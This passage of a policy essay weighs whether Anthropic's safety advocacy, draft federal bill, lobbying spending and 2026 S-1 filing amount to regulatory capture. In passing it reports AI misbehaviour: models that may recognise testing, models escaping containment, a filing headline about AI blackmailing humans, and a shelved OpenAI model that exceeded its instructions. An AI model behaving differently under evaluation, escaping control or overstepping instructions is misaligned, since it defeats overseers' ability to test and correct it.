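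New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It requires them to register with the state but not to obtain a licence. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress and became the main target of the industry's election spending.

Illinois has enacted AI safeguards in SB 315. In 2026, OpenAI's policy executives objected to a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported and suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A company can support regulation in one state partly to avoid different regulation in another. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts.

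None of these state laws requires a licence or imposes heavy costs on small firms, and a state can't override the laws of other states. Judged by the checklist, these laws give little support to the theory that large developers are using strict rules to keep out startups.

### Sacks, LeCun and Anthropic's replies

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (also quoted in The Decoder). He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

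Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. The exemption is a better answer than a declaration of good intentions because anyone can check it in the text of the law.

The number of state AI bills also counts against Sacks's claim about responsibility. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted. Anthropic publicly backed very few of them. Sacks's claim is more plausible if he meant only bills about catastrophic risk, but those bills exempt small companies.

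LeCun made his accusation a month later, after Anthropic reported an AI-run cyberattack. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by calling for stricter regulation, and LeCun replied that companies wanted to scare legislators into rules that would shut out open models. His charge differs from Sacks's in its supposed victims, who are developers of downloadable models, some of them very large, rather than startups in general.

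SB 53 doesn't ban open models or set stricter duties for them. Developers of open and closed models alike have to publish a safety plan. Amodei has since denied that Anthropic sought a ban on open models. The shutdown requirement in the original SB 1047 would have been better evidence for LeCun's charge, but his employer lobbied against that bill, and Anthropic didn't support it until Wiener had weakened it.

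### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Most of the pressure that companies put on legislators leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers. Thirteen interviews were with Americans and four with Europeans. They did not contact anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which ones mattered most in AI.

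| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics through money and computing power | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The interviewees mostly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, and two of these doubted it. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other said that developers had not yet found a profitable market to protect, a claim that was reasonable in early 2024 but no longer is. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

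They also described companies setting the agenda by telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or by publishing voluntary rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as reassurance that they were being careful. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

The study is weaker evidence here because it took place before the fights over SB 1047 and left out the developers' own staff. People at AI startups might have talked more about barriers to entry.

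In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in news coverage. They read 100 articles, 75 from Reuters, and recorded 249 instances of 27 tactics. The most common justification companies and governments gave was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Fear of an AI catastrophe wasn't among the 11 arguments that recurred. But Birhane and colleagues built their list of tactics partly from the history of tobacco, oil and drug companies, which usually resist regulation, so they may have been less likely to notice a company that wanted more of it. The labels also took some judgement. Two readers labelled each article separately and at first agreed completely on only 21.

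*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that powerful industries facing regulation usually deny the risks and delay action. Anthropic's warnings are unusual by that standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. It expresses more concern about professions such as law and medicine, which might use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

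### Money for and against regulation

The largest sums have come from people who want less regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Since August 2025 it has received more than $140 million from industry donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Meta put $65 million into its own election effort and later withdrew $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes.

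Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of a network that two former members of Congress had founded to counter Leading the Future. The gift was about a seventh of what Leading the Future had raised. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying has nothing to do with safety, including at least $90,000 it spent in a year in California on policies that favour data centres.

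By late October 2026 Leading the Future had reported about $35 million in campaign spending, a quarter of what it had raised. It spent $8.16 million of that opposing Bores, far more than it spent on any other candidate. Legislators thinking of sponsoring a similar bill will probably remember this, whether or not the money changed any votes.

The theory that strict rules hurt small companies fits the donations from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, but not those from Brockman and Meta, because such rules should protect established companies like OpenAI and Meta. Unless Brockman and Meta misunderstand their own business, they expect safety laws to hurt large developers more than help them.

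If frightening the public is a sign of regulatory capture, opponents of AI regulation have shown it too. A non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat, according to *Wired*. A watchdog group also linked the non-profit to fake accounts, one of which posed as an AI critic and posted memes about using violence to stop AI. The non-profit said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

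### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The computing threshold is one-tenth of SB 1047's, but the financial test exempts small companies.

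On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the main terms:

- Developers must publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Independent evaluators registered with the department assess developers and their models. Developers may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
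- The government may block a model only if there is a foreseeable and imminent danger that it will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.
- The department can't order a shutdown itself. It must ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency may act on its own.
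- The bill overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The most surprising part of Anthropic's draft was its preemption of state laws. In June 2025 Amodei had argued in the *New York Times* against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Its June 2026 framework said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", a line quoted alongside the draft in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Whether Anthropic contradicted itself therefore depends on whether its draft was a strong federal law.

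### What safety advocates objected to

Most safety advocates who commented thought it was not. In remarks collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. State courts already have general powers to stop a company from doing something dangerous, and eight states were then asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. On Calvin's reading, the draft would let only the federal government enforce an order suspending a model, and would set a very high bar for doing so. The Commerce Department would have to show that no other measure would work, and a judge would have to consider the harm a shutdown might do to the developer.

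Others compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from creating new duties in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. In return, it would have given the federal government strong powers to write detailed rules and shut models down in an emergency. Anthropic's draft would have given the government hardly any rule-making power and a weaker emergency power, and it would have overridden existing state laws as well as new ones. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read as if business interests had outweighed the company's concern for safety.

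Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft a "pretty reasonable" safety bill and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred some parts of it to the FRONTIER Act, including the evaluators' access to information. But he objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators. Developers would choose and pay them, so evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The questions people have raised about METR's independence would then apply to every evaluator, with the added concern that developers were paying them.

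Bullock also suggested an honourable reason for the weak emergency power, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse a power to shut down models. Anthropic had reason to fear this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Fear of the president explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why it would take powers away from the states. A company that distrusted Washington should want the states to keep those powers as a counterweight.

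### The company's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that thezvi quotes. He said the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He then answered the main criticisms.

On preemption, Cimino said the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law to the states. Anthropic would revise the text so that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for any bill that left state regulation untouched. That does constrain what can pass, but a company doesn't have to include preemption in its first proposal.

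He compared the judge's role in blocking models to existing law on workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. Thezvi replied that the workplace law lets a judge stop a dangerous activity without first notifying the company, and that a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the draft's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define which risks developers must plan for and disclose. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for a report may be far too high for an emergency order. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, was far below both thresholds.

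Cimino also pointed to changes Anthropic had made after that attack. The draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and require a report when a model escaped containment and reached outside systems. Even thezvi called the power over internal use a big improvement. By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

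### Does the draft fit the charge better?

The table applies the checklist to the draft and two of the California bills, on the assumption that the draft kept the size limits in Anthropic's June framework.

| Sign of capture | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fixed costs for small firms | No | No | No |
| Thresholds that catch only rivals | No, but some duties were harder for open models | No | No |
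| Licence for developers | No | No | No |
| Removes stricter state law | No | No | Yes |

The draft fits the charge of capture better than the state bills do, but in the opposite way from what Sacks and LeCun describe. It would have done nothing to keep startups out, and its main benefit, fewer and weaker constraints, would have gone to every large developer, including Anthropic's rivals. Giving legislators a finished text also influences what they discuss, which matches what Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. Trade groups that opposed the state laws have wanted preemption for years.

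It was still only an attempt at capture, because Congress hasn't passed the bill. Arguably, the bill would also have served the public. If ten states set ten different reporting deadlines, developers could waste effort they might otherwise spend on safety, and a national law would protect people in states that have no rules. That argument would be stronger if the draft had kept the strictest state standard in each area. Anthropic's own June framework instead called for Congress to override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than both the framework and some existing state laws on reporting deadlines, internal use and the types of risk covered.

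The reaction to the draft also counts against the theory that safety groups act for Anthropic. Encode had backed the same Massachusetts bill as Anthropic only weeks earlier, but one of Encode's leaders was among the first to attack the draft. If these groups were part of a strategy to capture regulation, they would probably have praised the draft.

Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November, Amodei asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Trahan had announced the same change to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then Democrats, who mostly resist preemption, had won both houses of Congress in the midterms. Preemption had become much harder to pass, so Anthropic gave up little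 by dropping its support for it, and its change of position is only weak evidence that the company had been persuaded.

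## The 2026 calls to slow down and Anthropic's stock-market listing

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was lobbying Congress and preparing to sell shares to the public. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development twice in those months, once before the listing and once just after it. Critics say such warnings helped to sell the shares. Outsiders can check this by comparing what Anthropic told investors in its S-1 with what it told everyone else. An American company must file an S-1 before it sells shares to the public, and the document carries legal liability for false statements.

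| Date in 2026 | Calls to slow down | Steps towards the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its S-1 |
| July | 1,224 employees of frontier developers sign an open letter | |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | |
| 26 October | | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly |
| 19 November | | Trading in the shares begins |
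| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay, and OpenAI's leaders publish a statement | |

Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft in June, so every call in the table came after the company had started the listing process. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so he didn't invent the danger for the listing, but he may still have timed his 2026 call to suit it.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's first essay

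The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi. Endorsing it required little sacrifice, because the letter describes the pressure on companies not to slow down unilaterally, which also gives each company an excuse not to do so.

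Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. According to the website The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

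Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto also found readers who called the essay a marketing ploy for Anthropic's listing and others who thought it asked for far too little.

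### Did a funded network amplify Coxon?

Conservative commentators soon argued that Coxon's resignation was a campaign by groups with shared funders. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* makes the fullest case, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that Coxon had received a scholarship. Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
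|---|---|
| The press knew beforehand | The *Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post |
| Safety advocates spread the posts at once | Nathan Calvin, Peter Wildeford and Daniel Kokotajlo, who work for three advocacy groups, shared them within 15 minutes, and an employee of Coefficient Giving was the 14th person to do so |
| Coxon had advice from an advocate | Kokotajlo says he counselled him before he resigned |
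| A public relations firm helped him | Two unnamed people and an email of 9 September |
| Donors connect the people involved | A $20,000 scholarship for Coxon in 2022 from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, and grants to some of the groups from Jaan Tallinn's fund |

Kokotajlo's own statement comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The evidence about the firm DEY. Ideas + Influence comes from Pirate Wires, a news site focused on Silicon Valley. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises the Pirate Wires report and notes that the report doesn't dispute what Coxon said about the risk.

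When a Fox News interviewer asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he later told the *Washington Post* that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, but that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to amplify it. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Fox was misleading, but his narrower answer to the *Post* may be true, because the firm's email dates from the day after his post.

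Friends and advocates did help Coxon, and some of them had the same donors. Nobody has shown that a donor organised it, and Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The column lists grants of $516,000 to Calvin's group and more than $2 million to Kokotajlo's, but its third grant went to the AI Policy Institute, and Wildeford works for a different group, the AI Policy Network. The firm has also worked for more than one camp. Its clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

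The theory has another problem if the campaign was meant to serve Anthropic's owners. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, and the campaign told millions of people that the company was gambling with their lives seven weeks before it published its S-1. As a way to protect his investment, this would make sense only if danger attracts investors.

Coxon's motives seem easier to defend than his candour. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either company, but thinks his fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested and still owns shares in OpenAI, whose value his warning could only reduce. But his evidence was thin. He revealed no hidden incident, and when *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet". His warning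 was a forecast, so readers have to judge it by the arguments for it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked in September how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. The eventual wording was that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. The table compares several statements the company made to the two audiences.

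| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI doing AI research | It would be "dangerous and ill-advised" to let AI build its successors without people | AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| Pace | The industry should slow down enough for safety to keep up | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |
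| Cost of safety | Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" |

Most of the investors' column comes from the S-1 as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) and Tech Trenches. The line about releases comes from a version that Reuters saw a month earlier, described in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

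Anthropic therefore told both audiences that AI might cause a catastrophe and that safety costs money. It was vaguer with investors, since the lines reporters quoted include no probability. The biggest difference is about pace, because the September essay might lead readers to expect fewer releases, but Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on releasing new models continuously. The statements are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but won't do it alone, which is the position it took when it dropped its pause pledge.

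Legal liability makes only some of these statements more credible. An investor can sue over a false statement of fact, but a claim that something "could" happen is hard to disprove. The most credible statements are therefore about the present. Anthropic said that its own models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, some of it on safety, and it would risk a lawsuit if it exaggerated this. Anthropic also said that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and a product that its maker can't fully test would attract few buyers.

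Anthropic's S-1 presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, as both a danger and a plan. Anthropic warned that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei's public objection is to a loop with no human involvement, so the plan doesn't strictly contradict him, but a company that must close the loop to survive will be tempted to remove people from it.

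Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of sales. A company with such obligations has to grow quickly, and Anthropic would find it very hard to fund a long pause, even with the $131 billion it has on hand.

Outside shareholders have little power to demand faster growth by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would hurt employees who are paid partly in stock. But if the company weakens safety after the listing, the founders can't easily blame a shareholder vote.

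Anthropic disclosed more about its safety spending to the public than to investors. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in the prospectus.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Reporters emphasized the length of the risk section, and it is long compared with that of SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company.

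| Document | Pages on risk | Pages in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus (main body) | 38 | 277 | 14% |
| Anthropic's prospectus in September (main body) | 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic's S-1 in October (whole filing) | 93 | 335 | 28% |

In September, Anthropic described its business in 48 pages and its risks in 80. But SpaceX is only one comparison, and many of the risks Anthropic listed have nothing to do with rogue AI, including competition, the loss of key staff, the dispute with the Pentagon and an unusual ownership structure.

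Companies must disclose the main risks to an investment, and their lawyers have good reason to list too many. An investor who loses money can sue over a risk the company left out, but has a much weaker case over one it disclosed. Even a small chance of a large judgment can justify adding a paragraph about a remote risk. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Both a cynical company and a sincere one would therefore mention extinction once their staff had discussed it in public, so the mention is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity or cynicism.

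Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the S-1 treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Harm to a person wrongly accused by a fraud-detection program, or to a doctor who loses skills by relying on AI, matters there only if the company might have to pay. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about risks to everyone else. His complaint resembles those of AI ethics scholars, but it applies more to securities law than to Anthropic, since prospectuses exist to protect investors.

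### Does danger sell shares?

If danger helps to sell shares, Anthropic had reason to emphasise it in the S-1. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very great, believes Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording is passive, but Anthropic did say that people had raised the concern "both within our organization" and outside it, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Readers who fear extinction less than Mowshowitz does may still find the filing alarming.

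Anthropic also listed its own warnings as a risk, telling investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", a line Chakravorti quotes. This would be an odd admission if the warnings were meant only to raise the share price, although a lawyer would include it whether or not the warnings had that effect.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, has a more plausible commercial theory. He told the Associated Press that investors and suppliers will prefer the companies that look safest, which leaves less money for smaller competitors and builds "a wall or a moat". On this theory, investors buy the shares because the company has a reputation for caution, and the danger matters only because it makes caution valuable. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told investors that safety is a collective responsibility and that "the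 market will reward it". But investors had shown no sign of caring when an outside group lowered Anthropic's safety rating, so they may reward a reputation for safety more than safe practices.

The timing also counts against the theory that the warnings helped sell the shares. Anthropic mentioned a delayed training run in the risk section of its S-1 before the listing, where few people would notice it, and Amodei promoted the delay in an essay eleven days after trading began. A company that wanted to use restraint to raise its offering price should have promoted the delay before the listing. However, founders, staff and early investors still owned most of the company in late November, so they could benefit from a higher share price.

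### The delayed training run

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. He also said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

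The S-1 had already disclosed a delay. In a passage Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic said it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to harden its protection against theft. The essay put the delay at six weeks or more and added alignment as a reason. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a decision that makes a model safer can also cost the company sales.

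Anthropic's researchers kept working, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. But it put the general release of newer frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. That hold may cost more in the short run than the training delay, because Anthropic could otherwise sell those models soon, while a model that starts training in January can't earn anything for months.

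*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much the six-week wait would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The group's model gives a median delay of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the wait, so the run can start later with better methods. The estimate depends on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development. It also measures something different from Amodei's claim, because a company that waits six weeks can fall behind its competitors even if the field as a whole hardly slows.

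Outsiders can verify very little of this, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Tech Trenches, despite its hostility, accepts that Anthropic probably rescheduled something, because a false statement in the S-1 would be legally dangerous. But the S-1 passage supports only a delay of "more than a month", and outsiders can't tell whether the run would have been ready in November anyway. Embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish what they found. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so even an evaluator with good access may not be able to show readers how it reached its conclusion.

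Shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. Tech Trenches infers that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost, but notes that MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. The inference also fails because investors had been able to read about a delay since 26 October, so its cost should already have been in the price. The essay's new information was the minimum of six weeks, the possible extension, the hold on releases and the proposals for a law. The rise came from some mixture of this information and the index funds' buying, and one morning's trading isn't enough to separate their effects.

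Anthropic's rivals showed no sign of slowing in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's listing. Weeks earlier, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* had cited a *Washington Post* report that leading companies, including Anthropic, were still releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down. A rival may still have postponed a training run without announcing it. OpenAI had paused training in September, but it did so because of its own accidents.

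### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's two

Amodei's second essay also outlined a law for frontier developers. Amodei lists five principles, which Lifland quotes in more detail:

1. Risk assessments. A company assesses the dangers each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
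3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer gives outside assessors roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier. Models that pass certain levels of capability can go ahead only with matching improvements in safety and security.

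The government could block releases, training and internal use when the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the speed limit on itself, with an exemption for safety research. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 120 days and normally uses it for research immediately. With a 14-day wait, it could use the newest model for 106 of those days, or 88% of the time, compared with 30 days, or 25%, under a 90-day wait.

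Lifland likes the idea and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout that period. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said who checks the 14-day wait, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. Amodei writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

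The day Amodei's essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement called *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and said developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

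To set the levels, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its progress despite the commercial sensitivity. But perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, so it could miss abilities and faults that a model acquires later, such as the persistence that made OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its instructions.

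OpenAI named no threshold, date or enforcement body, so its promise commits it to little so far. Its stated reason for wanting common rules is consistent with the claim that market pressure shapes safety decisions. It said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would avoid putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

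### A moat or a token gesture

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, criticized Amodei's proposals on two grounds. He said that rules designed for companies with many lawyers would let established developers write them and shut others out. Tech Trenches similarly says that Anthropic can easily bear the costs of testing, evaluators and waiting periods after an $81 billion share offering, while a newcomer would have far less money to cover them. Le Pogam also accused Amodei of ignoring how officials might abuse the power to stop a model. The second charge is unfair, because Amodei asked for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, though he left its details open.

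The waiting period works partly against this. It applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it slows the leaders most and gives companies behind them time to catch up. A newcomer faces the costs only when it nears the frontier, and by then it is spending billions of dollars on computing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. A developer seeking protection would have asked for compliance to count as a defence. The new principles were also stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had shown to members of Congress weeks earlier, and it is not yet clear which version its lobbyists will promote.

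Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press in September that the companies wanted to pick their own assessors rather than get more oversight from that agency. Amodei's November proposal of tests by the government or licensed organisations partly addresses his criticism. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts from dangers such as the military use of AI. The five principles do little to address that complaint.

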